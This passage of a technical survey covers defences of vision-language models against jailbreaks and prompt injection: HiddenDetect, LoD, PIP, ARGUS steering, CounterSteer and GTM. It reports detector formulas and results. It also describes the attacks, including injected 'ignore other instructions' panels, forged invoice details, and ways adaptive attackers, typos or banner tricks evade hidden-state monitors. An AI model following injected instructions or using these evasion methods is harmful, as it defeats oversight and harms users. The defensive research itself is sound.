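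Some defences, such as GTM and AVERT, avoid these problems by leaving the encoder unchanged and working on the image tokens. A much simpler defence adds random noise to each picture before the model processes it. In the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, this raised the performance under attack of an otherwise undefended LLaVA from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker accounted for random noise when computing the picture. They caution that the result does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

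### Readable text

Adversarial fine-tuning in principle offers no protection against instructions written in an image. Black letters on a white page change colour values by up to 255 steps, far more than any of these studies allow. Raising the limit would not help, because the model still has to read documents.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of HADES, a jailbreak that puts the harmful part of a request into the picture as text and adds a harmful image. In *Robust-LLaVA*, HADES succeeded in 62.4 per cent of attempts with the original CLIP, 55.9 per cent with FARE and 55.8 per cent with Sim-CLIP. The retrained encoders may have lowered the success rate slightly only because they read text less well. In that case, the protection would come from the same weakness that makes them worse at reading invoices and signs, and a model that read better would lose that protection.

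## Detecting attacks from hidden states: HiddenDetect and later detectors

A vision-language model sometimes answers a harmful request even though its hidden states resemble those that normally come before a refusal. A detector can use this by computing a score from the hidden states as the model processes the input, without changing the encoder or the language model. The developer can block the answer if the score is too high. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a shift in the hidden states from a refusal state to a jailbreak state, and measures this shift in LLaVA-1.5 for harmful, adversarial and harmless inputs. Researchers designed most detectors of this kind to catch jailbreaks, not injected instructions.

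### How HiddenDetect scores an input

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a model's hidden states point towards words of refusal. The researchers first gave a model harmful combinations of pictures and text and listed the words that appeared most often in its refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The researchers also applied this matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, took the five highest-scoring entries at each layer and added any related to refusal. They repeated this until they found few new ones. The published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly".

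The refusal vector r has one number for each vocabulary entry: 1 if the entry is on the list and 0 if it is not. To check a new input, the detector takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer l, before the model has written anything, and converts it into vocabulary scores hₗ. It then calculates the cosine similarity

Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖),

which is high when the listed words score well compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

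Some layers separate harmful from harmless inputs better than others. To find them, Jiang and colleagues averaged Fₗ over six harmful and six harmless example prompts and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They kept the range from the first to the last layer at which this difference was larger than at the final layer. In a 32-layer version of LLaVA-1.6, this range was layers 16 to 29. For jailbreaks written in images, using all layers instead reduced the detector's accuracy substantially, and using only the layers outside the range made it no better than guessing.

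The final score is the area under the curve of Fₗ across the chosen layers. If three neighbouring layers had values of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.12, the area would be (0.10 + 0.14)/2 + (0.14 + 0.12)/2 = 0.25. The detector classes the input as unsafe if the area exceeds a threshold that the developer sets.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests. It peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the peak came late, which suggests the model detects the danger too late to refuse.

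### What AUROC measures

Studies of detectors usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Suppose a detector gives two attacks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless inputs scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless input, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

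In its developers' tests on four collections of text and image jailbreaks, HiddenDetect had an average AUROC of 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. GradSafe, the best of the other detectors, scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72. It uses gradients of the model's parameters instead of hidden states.

### Training without attack examples

A detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss new ones. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, therefore trained theirs, called LoD, without any. They used 100 harmless questions and 100 plainly harmful ones, each with a matching generated picture, to train a probe at every layer. If e is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, the probe estimates the probability that the input is unsafe as

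C(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b),

where training sets the weights w and the number b, and the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the layers where the probe was at least 90 per cent accurate. Each input then has a short list S of probabilities, one per layer.

An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learned to reproduce these lists for 320 harmless inputs. It reproduces unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so the detector flags an input when the error ‖Ŝ − S‖² between the reconstructed list Ŝ and the original list S is large. The probabilities were lower for jailbreaks than for plainly harmful questions, but on average still well above those for harmless inputs.

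The researchers compared LoD with five other detectors on LLaVA-1.6, using five attacks. MML disguises the request as a puzzle with mirrored text and scrambled words, and JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form. HADES combines harmful text and images. VAJM is the perturbation attack from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and UMK adds computed text to a perturbed image. The table gives the AUROC of LoD and the two other detectors that use information from inside the model.

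| Attack | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| JOOD | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| HADES | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAJM | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| UMK | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

GradSafe's average of 0.73 is mediocre, but its results varied widely between attacks. It separated MML attacks from benign inputs perfectly, yet ranked nearly all UMK attacks as safer than benign inputs. Reversing its scores would detect UMK but ruin its results on the other attacks. An attacker who can choose the method will use one that the detector misses, so the lowest figure matters more than the average.

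HiddenDetect may score low on MML because it takes its measurements before the model writes the first word of its answer, when the model may not yet have solved the puzzle that hides the request.

### Attention to an unrelated question

Other detectors look for signs that someone has altered the pixels. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a question unrelated to the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?". It discards the answer but records how strongly the model attends to each image token while generating the answer's first token.

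The main tests used InstructBLIP, which represents each picture with 32 image tokens. Its language model has 32 layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and PIP keeps the largest weight for each token at each layer. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per picture. When the question had a yes-or-no answer, clean pictures produced fairly regular patterns, which altered pictures disturbed. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 5,000 clean pictures and versions of them altered by up to 8/255. A simple rule using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90 per cent of altered pictures, but also flagged about 15 per cent of clean ones.

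The full classifier caught 96.5 per cent of altered pictures and flagged about 1 per cent of clean ones. It also worked on pictures that other researchers had altered using different models, catching between 98 and 100 per cent on four versions of InstructBLIP. It caught fewer pictures when the changes were smaller, with 83 per cent at 4/255 and only 38 per cent at 2/255. Retrained encoders such as FARE resist small changes best, so the two defences might complement each other. A developer who combined them would have to train PIP again for the new encoder, because attention patterns differ between models.

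### Similarity to 70 descriptions

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use only the image encoder and the text encoder that was trained with it. They compare the picture's vector z with the vectors t₁ to t₇₀ of 70 general descriptions, which cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The result is a response profile:

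s = [cos(z, t₁), cos(z, t₂), …, cos(z, t₇₀)].

A perturbation that makes the encoder mistake a ship for a bird may also disturb the other similarities. The researchers summarise the profile in 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the picture as clean or altered. Some of the numbers describe the average and highest similarity in each category. Others measure whether related descriptions have similar values, how far the profile lies from those of clean pictures, and how much it changes after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. The measures of change improved detection most, but they require the encoder to process three more versions of each picture, which raised the time per picture from 13 to about 30 milliseconds.

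The detector had an AUROC between 0.90 and nearly 1 when trained on one type of attack and tested on others. The researchers tested it on CLIP-style models that label pictures, not on chat models, and used attacks that caused wrong labels. Many chat models use a CLIP encoder, so a developer could in principle check a picture this way before the language model receives the picture's tokens.

### Injections that ask for nothing harmful

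Attackers often inject requests for things a user might also want, such as a product recommendation. HiddenDetect measures how similar a model's hidden states are to words such as "sorry" and "criminal", so it would probably miss these injections. Its tests included only attacks meant to produce harmful content.

HiddenDetect can also flag harmless prompts, because half its word list names dangers and crimes instead of expressing refusal. XSTest is a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. With LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.87 on XSTest and 0.98 on another set of text prompts.

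LoD's autoencoder looks for unusual patterns in a list of estimates of how unsafe the input is. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder the raw hidden states instead, its average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model. The detector therefore depends on signs of harm, and an injected advertisement may produce normal estimates and go undetected.

PIP and response profiles do not have this limitation, since they were designed to detect altered pixels whatever the attacker's goal. The attacks in PIP's main tests were meant only to change the model's answer. But an instruction written in ordinary letters needs no perturbation, so there is no obvious reason for either detector to flag it. An advertisement in plain writing could therefore escape both kinds of detector. ARGUS instead uses probes trained on injected instructions.

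### Attacks or unfamiliar pictures

A detector can score well by learning how the test collections differ. If the attacks are mostly pictures of text and the harmless inputs are mostly photographs, a detector that only recognises text will look successful. In HiddenDetect's image tests, the attacks came from collections of pictures of text and generated pictures, while the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models. MM-Vet includes some questions about text in pictures, but its format differs from that of the attacks. Jiang and colleagues used a better control in one of their text tests, where half the harmless questions followed the same step-by-step format as the jailbreaks.

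Liang and colleagues used the same image generator to make the harmless and harmful pictures for training LoD, so the probes could not rely on picture style. The questions came from different collections, however, so the probes could still learn differences in wording.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless test inputs. Those in the table above come from tests using SEED-Bench, a collection of questions about pictures. Another version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used MM-Vet2, a more demanding collection. The next table shows LoD's results on LLaVA using each collection as the harmless inputs. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks caught when the detector is allowed to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless inputs.

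| Attack | AUROC, SEED-Bench | AUROC, MM-Vet2 | Caught, SEED-Bench | Caught, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 1.00 | 0.96 | 100 | 0 |
| JOOD | 1.00 | 0.97 | 100 | 44 |
| HADES | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 98 |
| VAJM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 80 |
| UMK | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100 | 22 |

The AUROC hardly changed, but the detector went from catching every MML attack to catching none. The MML attacks all scored between 0.44 and 0.54. No harmless input from SEED-Bench scored above 0.24, but some from MM-Vet2 scored as high as 0.75, so the threshold had to be higher than every MML score to flag only 1 per cent of the MM-Vet2 inputs. One harmless request, for program code to reproduce a figure, scored higher than an MML attack.

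A lower threshold catches MML but raises more false alarms. For their other tests, Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 10 per cent of a separate set of harmless inputs exceeded it. Harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics scored far below the attacks on average, but false alarms come from the highest-scoring harmless inputs, which an average does not show. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. Their own method learns from both harmless and malicious inputs.

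PIP had a similar problem. It flagged about 1 per cent of clean pictures from COCO, the collection used in its training, but 10 per cent of clean pictures from ImageNet. With ten clean ImageNet pictures for every altered one, about half of its alarms were false. Asking three unrelated questions and requiring an alarm on all three lowered the false-alarm rate to about 6 per cent, but also lowered the share of altered pictures caught from 94 to 90 per cent.

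Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, tested whether a detector works on collections it was not trained on. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of single layers, using one collection of jailbreaks and one of harmless inputs. For nearly every layer, the results were almost perfect on new examples from the same collections. On other collections, accuracy for every layer of the model Janus-Pro was 80 per cent or lower in at least one case.

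To improve on this, they searched for the smallest set of hidden-state entries whose suppression turns a jailbroken model's harmful answer into a refusal, then trained a classifier on those entries from several layers. On LLaVA-1.5, with at most 5 per cent false alarms, the classifier caught 94 per cent of perturbation attacks after training on JailBreakV, a varied collection that did not include them. It caught 52 per cent after training only on FigStep, which consists of text written in images. Even with better-chosen entries, the classifier evidently still needed varied training examples.

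In the same tests, HiddenDetect caught 34 to 55 per cent of attacks, depending on the type, and GradSafe caught 53 to 86 per cent. Jiang and colleagues had found HiddenDetect clearly better than GradSafe, so the ranking of detectors depends on the models, attacks and harmless inputs in the test.

### Use in products and evasion

HiddenDetect, LoD and PIP need access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model cannot add them. The company that runs the model could add them, and LoD takes only 0.25 seconds per input on LLaVA. Researchers from Alibaba worked on HiddenDetect and LoD, and researchers from Tencent worked on PIP. Their papers describe experiments with open models, so they do not show whether any company checks uploaded pictures or recordings this way.

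An attacker who knows how a hidden-state monitor works can try to design an input that keeps the monitor's score low. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover future attacks of this kind. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attacks designed against response profiles. The AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.86, from at least 0.98 for the same types of attack on a similar encoder.

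## ARGUS: probes for injected instructions in images, video and sound

Detectors based on refusal look for signs of harm, so they may miss an injected order to recommend a product or open a link. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead examined whether a model's hidden states show whose instruction it is following, the user's or the attacker's. They think the two instructions compete inside the model. If some direction in the hidden states separates following the user from following the attacker, a defender could push the model back towards the user's request. In principle this would work whatever the injected instruction is, and whether it arrives in a picture, a video or a recording. Lu and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026.

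### Two answers to the same input

The researchers built their own dataset because existing ones covered only images and narrow applications. Each example contains an ordinary question about an image, video or recording, and an injected instruction. For images, they wrote the instruction in black on a white panel and attached the panel to the edge of the image, so that it covered none of the original. For video, they turned such a panel into a three-second clip and inserted it at the beginning, middle or end. For sound, they used a speech synthesiser to read the instruction and spliced the speech into the recording.

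To train the probe, they gave the model each injected input twice, followed once by the correct answer to the user's question and once by the answer to the injected instruction. Suppose the user asks which animal is in a photograph and the panel tells the model to translate a sentence. One copy of the input then ends with "a dog" and the other with the translation. At every layer, the researchers recorded the hidden state a of the last token and fitted a linear probe of the same form as LoD's:

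P(a) = sigmoid(w · a + b).

Training sets the weights w and the number b so that P(a) is close to 0 when the answer follows the user and close to 1 when it follows the attacker. The probe's score is w · a + b, and a score above zero means "attacker".

The probe reads the language model's layers, after the encoder and projector have converted the picture or sound, and does not examine the encoder. The method therefore works for different kinds of input, although a developer has to train separate probes for each model and each kind of input.

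Lu and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for sound. In most layers of both models, the probes were nearly 100 per cent accurate on injected tasks that differed from those in training. The probes could not have relied on spotting the panel or the spliced speech, because these were present in both classes.

The paper's conclusion that the models "know which instruction they are following" goes further than this result. The researchers supplied the answers, so the models had not chosen between the instructions. A probe could also do well by recognising whether an answer relates to the picture. Answer length was another possible clue, since users' questions about pictures typically had one-word answers while many injected tasks had paragraph-long answers. To prevent the probe from relying on length, the researchers had the models rewrite both kinds of answer in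 short, medium and long forms, according to the supplement to the conference version, *ARGUS* (2026).

### Steering towards the user's request

Better evidence comes from changing the hidden states and observing what the model does. In activation steering, software adds a chosen vector to the hidden state as the model writes each token:

a′ = a + αv.

Here α is the strength of the change and v is a unit vector. The probe's weight vector w points towards "attacker", so the defence uses the opposite direction, v = −w/‖w‖.

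Steering in layers 8 to 18 had a marked effect for images, video and sound. Steering in the defence direction made the models carry out fewer injected instructions and answer more of the users' questions correctly, while steering in the opposite direction had the reverse effect. The direction therefore influences the models' behaviour. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of agents that read text, shows why this test is necessary. One direction in that study separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30 per cent.

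Strong enough steering stopped every injection in the validation tests, but the models then answered fewer questions correctly than they did without an attack. Lu and colleagues suggest that the steering may be too strong, or that its direction may also disturb something the model needs for its ordinary work.

To find a less harmful direction, they trained second and third probes whose weights had to be perpendicular to those of the earlier ones. At least two of the three probes exceeded 95 per cent accuracy for every kind of input, so more than one direction separates the two behaviours. The researchers then mixed these directions:

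V = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ,

where the shares c₁ to cₙ are positive and add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the shares, with the model's weights fixed, to make the correct answer to the user's question as likely as possible despite the injection.

### Three stages in one run of the model

The finished defence has three stages, which all take place while the model produces a single answer.

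The first stage is a separate probe that detects injections. The researchers trained it on inputs with and without an injected instruction. It reads an early layer, the sixth for images and video and the eighth for sound, just before the model writes its first token. If it finds no injection, the model answers as usual and the other two stages don't run.

If it does find one, the software steers the hidden states in the middle layers. It uses a fixed strength for the first token, to turn the model towards the user's request from the start. For each later token, it calculates the smallest change that brings the probe's score down to −τ, where τ is a safety margin. Subtracting α times w from the hidden state lowers the score by α‖w‖², which gives

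α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²).

For example, if the score is 3, the margin is 1 and the squared length of the weights is 4, the step is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. The new score is 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, which is on the user's side by the required margin. If the score is already −2, the formula gives a step of zero and the software changes nothing.

This formula comes from the first version of the paper, which sets the margin to an average distance from the probe's boundary but then uses it as a score. The conference version expresses both the score and the margin as distances, so the step becomes (w · a + b)/‖w‖ + τ along a direction of length 1. The same numbers then give a step of 3/2 + 1 = 2.5 and a new score of −2. The results for three additional models are identical in both versions, so the change presumably corrects the description and not the experiment.

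The last stage is a check at a late layer (20 or 25) when the model writes its final token. If a probe still classifies the answer as following the attacker, the software withholds it and gives a standard refusal. A service that displays answers word by word would have to hold them back until this check finishes, and an agent would have to delay its tool calls. A refusal also leaves the user without an answer, which would suit an attacker who only wants the assistant to fail.

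### Results and rival defences

The final test used 1,000 inputs of each kind. Every injection told the model to ignore other instructions and print a string of ten random characters. An attack counted as successful only if the model printed the exact string. The table shows the percentage of injected instructions that the models carried out.

| Defence | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
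| None | 25.1 | 28.2 | 12.6 |
| General warning in the system prompt | 10.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Order to ignore instructions in the input | 31.5 | 32.9 | 28.0 |
| Random noise | 7.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Removal by an editing model | 0.0 | 1.5 | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARGUS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With ARGUS, one injection in 1,000 succeeded for images, one for video and none for sound. The figures were the same when partial copies of the string also counted as successes.

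The next table shows how often the models answered the user's question correctly, in per cent, first without an injection and then with one.

| Defence | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 → 30.9 | 37.6 → 25.4 | 65.7 → 45.6 |
| General warning in the system prompt | 42.7 → 38.2 | 37.0 → 25.4 | 63.8 → 7.5 |
| Order to ignore instructions in the input | 49.4 → 24.5 | 36.1 → 21.8 | 65.7 → 24.3 |
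| Random noise | 46.8 → 34.3 | 23.3 → 18.7 | 41.0 → 42.8 |
| Removal by an editing model | 49.3 → 48.5 | 32.9 → 32.5 | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 40.7 → 41.1 | 37.2 → 35.9 | 60.9 → 55.8 |
| ARGUS | 49.6 → 46.3 | 37.6 → 37.8 | 65.7 → 58.0 |

ARGUS's detector made no mistakes in this test, so steering never began on clean inputs and accuracy on them did not fall. Under attack, ARGUS restored most of the lost accuracy for images and all of it for video. For sound, accuracy remained almost eight percentage points below the level without an attack.

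The warnings were unreliable. The general warning more than halved the attack success rate for images, but for sound it more than doubled the rate and left the model with few correct answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the injected instruction. Noise stopped the attacks in sound, but reduced the number of correct answers on clean recordings by more than a third.

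In this comparison, adversarial training means fine-tuning the whole model to prefer the user's instruction, not retraining the encoder as FARE does. Among the rival defences that worked for all three kinds of input, it was the strongest, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about nine points.

For images, using an editing model to delete the injected instruction before the vision-language model received the picture worked slightly better than ARGUS. It stopped every attack, and the vision-language model answered more questions correctly than it did with ARGUS. But editing took about 13 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video, whereas ARGUS added 3 milliseconds for an image, 4 for an audio recording and 6 for a video. A developer who processes a few pictures offline might still prefer editing.

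The researchers also tested ARGUS with one part removed at a time. Without the late check, the attack success rate was 4.3 per cent for images, 0.8 per cent for video and 1.0 per cent for sound. The near-zero rate for images therefore depends on withholding some answers as well as on steering. Searching for a better direction raised accuracy under attack by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The adaptive strength mattered less, raising accuracy by under one point for images and sound and lowering it very slightly for video.

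On three other small models, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 8.6 to 0.0 per cent for images (InternVL3.5-8B), from 15.4 to 0.2 for video (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and from 6.4 to 0.0 for sound (Qwen2-Audio-7B). Even without a defence, attacks succeeded less often on all three than on the original models, so ARGUS had less to prevent. Adversarial training did almost as well on two of them, with success rates of 0.3 per cent for images and 0.4 for sound.

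### How general the defence is

Lu and colleagues expect ARGUS to work against unfamiliar attacks, because every successful injection ends with the model following the wrong instruction. They tested part of this claim by using different injected tasks for training, validation and testing. However, the final test had only one form of instruction, and the method of injection never changed. A defence that handles new wording on a white panel may not handle a pop-up in a screenshot, lettering on a wall or an instruction hidden in a perturbed image. It is also unclear whether ARGUS would work against AudioHijack, whose recordings contain no spoken instruction.

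ARGUS may also miss disguised instructions. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a study of text models, compared blunt injections with ones hidden in a plausible story or role play. The hidden states for the two kinds differed at every layer, yet the same change to the late layers stopped both. This result is encouraging for the steering stage of ARGUS, but steering only begins if the early detector raises an alarm.

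All the models in the study are open and have about seven or eight billion parameters. As with HiddenDetect, customers of a closed model cannot add ARGUS themselves. The experiments also covered only one user request and one injected instruction at a time, a limitation the paper acknowledges. An agent in the middle of a long task may have to handle a system prompt, a user's request and several documents.

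The attacker in the study had no access to the model's weights and did not adapt the injections to the defence. The paper argues that such an attacker would find ARGUS difficult to bypass because it works on internal vectors. But Chen and colleagues tuned written text against commercial models using only the models' answers. They did not test ARGUS, though the same approach might work against it. The attacker could even use the standard refusal as a sign that an image had nearly succeeded.

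### Detecting the panel or the attack

As in HiddenDetect's image tests, the detector's score may partly reflect incidental differences between the examples with and without injections. Only the pictures with an injection had a white panel of text, so a probe that detected just the panel would have classified every picture correctly. Similarly, added speech is easy to detect in a recording of background noise, but not in a recording of a meeting.

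In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found this problem in a similar detector. They took recorded browsing sessions and placed a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot in each. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the words with scrambled characters but kept the banner's position, size, font and colour. The probe's AUROC for separating malicious banners from scrambled ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

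This comparison used only 20 screenshots of each kind, so a moderate difference remains possible. Li, Fan and Zhuang claim only that the high score cannot show that the probe detects malicious content. They do not claim that it ignores meaning altogether. A related paper gives the same finding in its title, *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*. Neither study tested ARGUS, and the criticism applies much more to ARGUS's detector than to its steering, which the ARGUS researchers tested by its effect on the model's behaviour.

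A simple, direct test of ARGUS would be to add a panel with a harmless notice, such as a museum's opening hours, and count the false alarms. The published benchmark contains no such pictures, but they would be common in ordinary use, since screenshots, invoices and road signs contain text, some phrased as commands.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, ran this kind of test on six open models acting as text agents. They trained ordinary injection probes, then tested them on a harmless notice formatted like the attacks, harmless instructions meant for human readers (such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop), and conversations with the injection removed. The second row of the table shows results for probes whose training examples included harmless notices and injection-free conversations. The figures are the median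 percentages of cases flagged in applications included in the probes' training data.

| Training of the probe | Injection removed | Harmless notice | Harmless instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 98 | 90 |
| With harmless counterparts | 17 | 11 | 33 |

The better training examples removed most of the false alarms, and developers could make similar examples for images and sound. In unfamiliar applications, the improved probes still raised few false alarms, but they flagged only 58 per cent of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary probes. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

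A false alarm in ARGUS does less damage than in a system that blocks everything it flags. The software steers the first token at full strength, then steers every later token that scores above −τ. Those would include many tokens on the user's side, because τ is the average distance of the user-following examples from the probe's boundary. Lu and colleagues added the detector because they expected unnecessary steering to reduce utility, but their main results do not show how large the reduction is.

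Typing mistakes can also make such probes miss injections. *Latent Undertow*, by David, Fomin and LeVi, found that about three common typing mistakes per message lowered an injection probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points, at a threshold allowing 1 per cent false alarms. The probe read the hidden state at a single position, as the ARGUS detector does. Combining several positions nearly eliminated the loss when the mistakes were close together, but only reduced it when they were spread out.

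### A later defence for text agents

No independent group appears to have repeated the ARGUS experiments with images, video or sound. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tried to use ARGUS's adaptive strength rule on text agents but obtained no valid measurement, so his attempt is not evidence for or against the method.

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, also uses steering but has no detector. While the model reads its input, CounterSteer subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden state of every token that came from a tool. An attacker therefore cannot escape the defence by fooling a detector, but steering can also reduce the model's performance on harmless material. On a standard test of agents, CounterSteer lowered attack success rates on five open models from 10–49 per cent to 0.6–7.9 per cent. The models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks.

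Unlike Lu and colleagues, Russinovich also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. On the two models tested most thoroughly, software that repeatedly rewrote the injections succeeded in 18 and 19 per cent of cases with the defence, and 67 and 73 per cent without it. Steering can therefore still help against adaptive attackers, at least for text, although their attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones.

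CounterSteer was much weaker when the attacker left the user's task in place and changed only a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. A search over different wordings found a successful attack in 13 of 18 cases. Probes on the injected text were little better than chance at predicting whether the model would adopt the false detail. Probes could detect this only as the model wrote the detail into its tool call, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.90, and steering at that point did not help.

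ARGUS might have the same weakness with a forged invoice. A false account number in a picture is not an instruction, and a model that copies it is still following the user's request to pay the bill. The attack therefore fits neither of the two classes on which Lu and colleagues trained their probe. Russinovich recommends combining steering with a separate control that checks where such a value came from before the agent uses it.

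## GTM and AVERT: removing the injected signal from image tokens

ARGUS steers a model back towards the user's request. Two defences published in 2026 instead remove the attacker's signal from the image tokens and let the model answer from what remains. Both do this for images with computed perturbations. Gradient Token Masking (GTM), by Zhang and colleagues, blanks out a few image tokens in every picture. *AVERT*, by Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, removes certain directions from all the image tokens, but only when the model's answer seems to depend on them. Neither defence requires retraining, and because neither looks for harmful content, both can in principle stop an injected advertisement as well as a jailbreak.

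### A few narrow stretches of tokens

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether an attack needs the whole image. They took an image, made with the method of Bailey and colleagues, that forced the open model Qwen2-VL to write a fixed string. They replaced a short run of neighbouring image tokens with zeros, measured how often the attack still worked, and repeated this at every position in the sequence. The success rate hardly changed at most positions but fell sharply at a few narrow stretches.

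A jailbreak picture and a picture with an adversarial patch gave similar results. All three published examples come from Qwen2-VL, so the evidence for the pattern is narrow. They show that the attack fails without certain tokens, but not that those tokens alone could produce it.

*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had reported something similar for jailbreaks. It compared the hidden states of tokens with those of a written safety instruction. The tokens furthest from the instruction made up between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent of the total. The SafePTR defence removes the most distant tokens in two early layers and restores them later, so that the model can still use them for ordinary work. But an injected advertisement might not stand out in this comparison, so GTM scores tokens differently.

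### Scoring tokens by their influence

GTM measures how strongly each image token affects the start of the answer. Let h₁ be the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The score of image token j is

sⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖.

The inner bars give the length of h₁. The symbol ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to token j, which lists how fast that length would change if each number in the token changed slightly. The outer bars reduce this list to a single number. Calculating the scores of all the image tokens takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

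A more obvious measure would be each token's effect on the probability of the attacker's text. Calculating this for the whole text is slow, so a defender might use only the first word. That fails when the attacker's text begins with the same word as an ordinary answer, such as "The". The model would have written "The" anyway, and its probability p is already close to 1. The logarithm of p changes with the model's raw score for the word at a rate of 1 − p. At p = 0.99 this rate is 0.01, a fiftieth of the rate at p = 0.5. The small remaining signal mostly reflects how the model usually begins a sentence and provides almost no information about the attack.

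Zhang and colleagues prove that their scores rank the tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's whole text would. The proof assumes that the hidden state influences the later words mainly along its own direction, and that the perturbation barely moves the image tokens. The second assumption is doubtful for self-interpreting images, which changed MiniGPT-4's vectors a great deal.

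In experiments, masking by either measure reduced the attack success rate to 0.9 per cent when the attacker's text began differently from the normal answer. When the two began alike, the rate was 31 per cent with first-word probability and 25 per cent with GTM's scores, a small improvement. The improvement was larger on JPS, a jailbreak that controls how the answer begins. JPS succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts without a defence, 32 per cent with first-word probability and 20 per cent with GTM.

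### The cost of masking every picture

GTM sets the highest-scoring 5 per cent of image tokens to zero, which would be about 29 of the 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. The model then writes its answer from the rest. Masking more than 5 per cent stopped few additional attacks and made ordinary answers worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested GTM on three open models against five goals of the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack. The attack's average success rate was between 91 and almost 100 per cent without GTM, and at most 1.6 per cent with it. GTM was less effective against a patch whose position in the picture varied, reducing the success rate from 48 to 14 per cent. It also masks only image tokens, and the jailbreak UMK, which combines a perturbed image with computed text, still succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, down from 98.

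The defence adds little delay, raising the average time per answer from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, but it makes ordinary answers less accurate. The MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 points according to the paper's appendix, although the main text reports virtually no loss. On a test of tiny details in large photographs, accuracy fell from 67.6 to 61.8 per cent. GTM masks the most influential tokens in every picture, attacked or not, and in an unattacked picture those may be the tokens needed to answer the user's question.

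### Directions that clean pictures rarely use

AVERT works on the values inside the model's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes a value vector for every token. A text token then receives a weighted sum of these vectors,

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … ,

where vₘ is the value of token m and aᵢₘ is the attention that token i pays to it. The text receives information about the picture only through such sums. If a perturbation adds the same vector to the values of all the image tokens, that vector reaches the text whichever part of the picture the text attends to.

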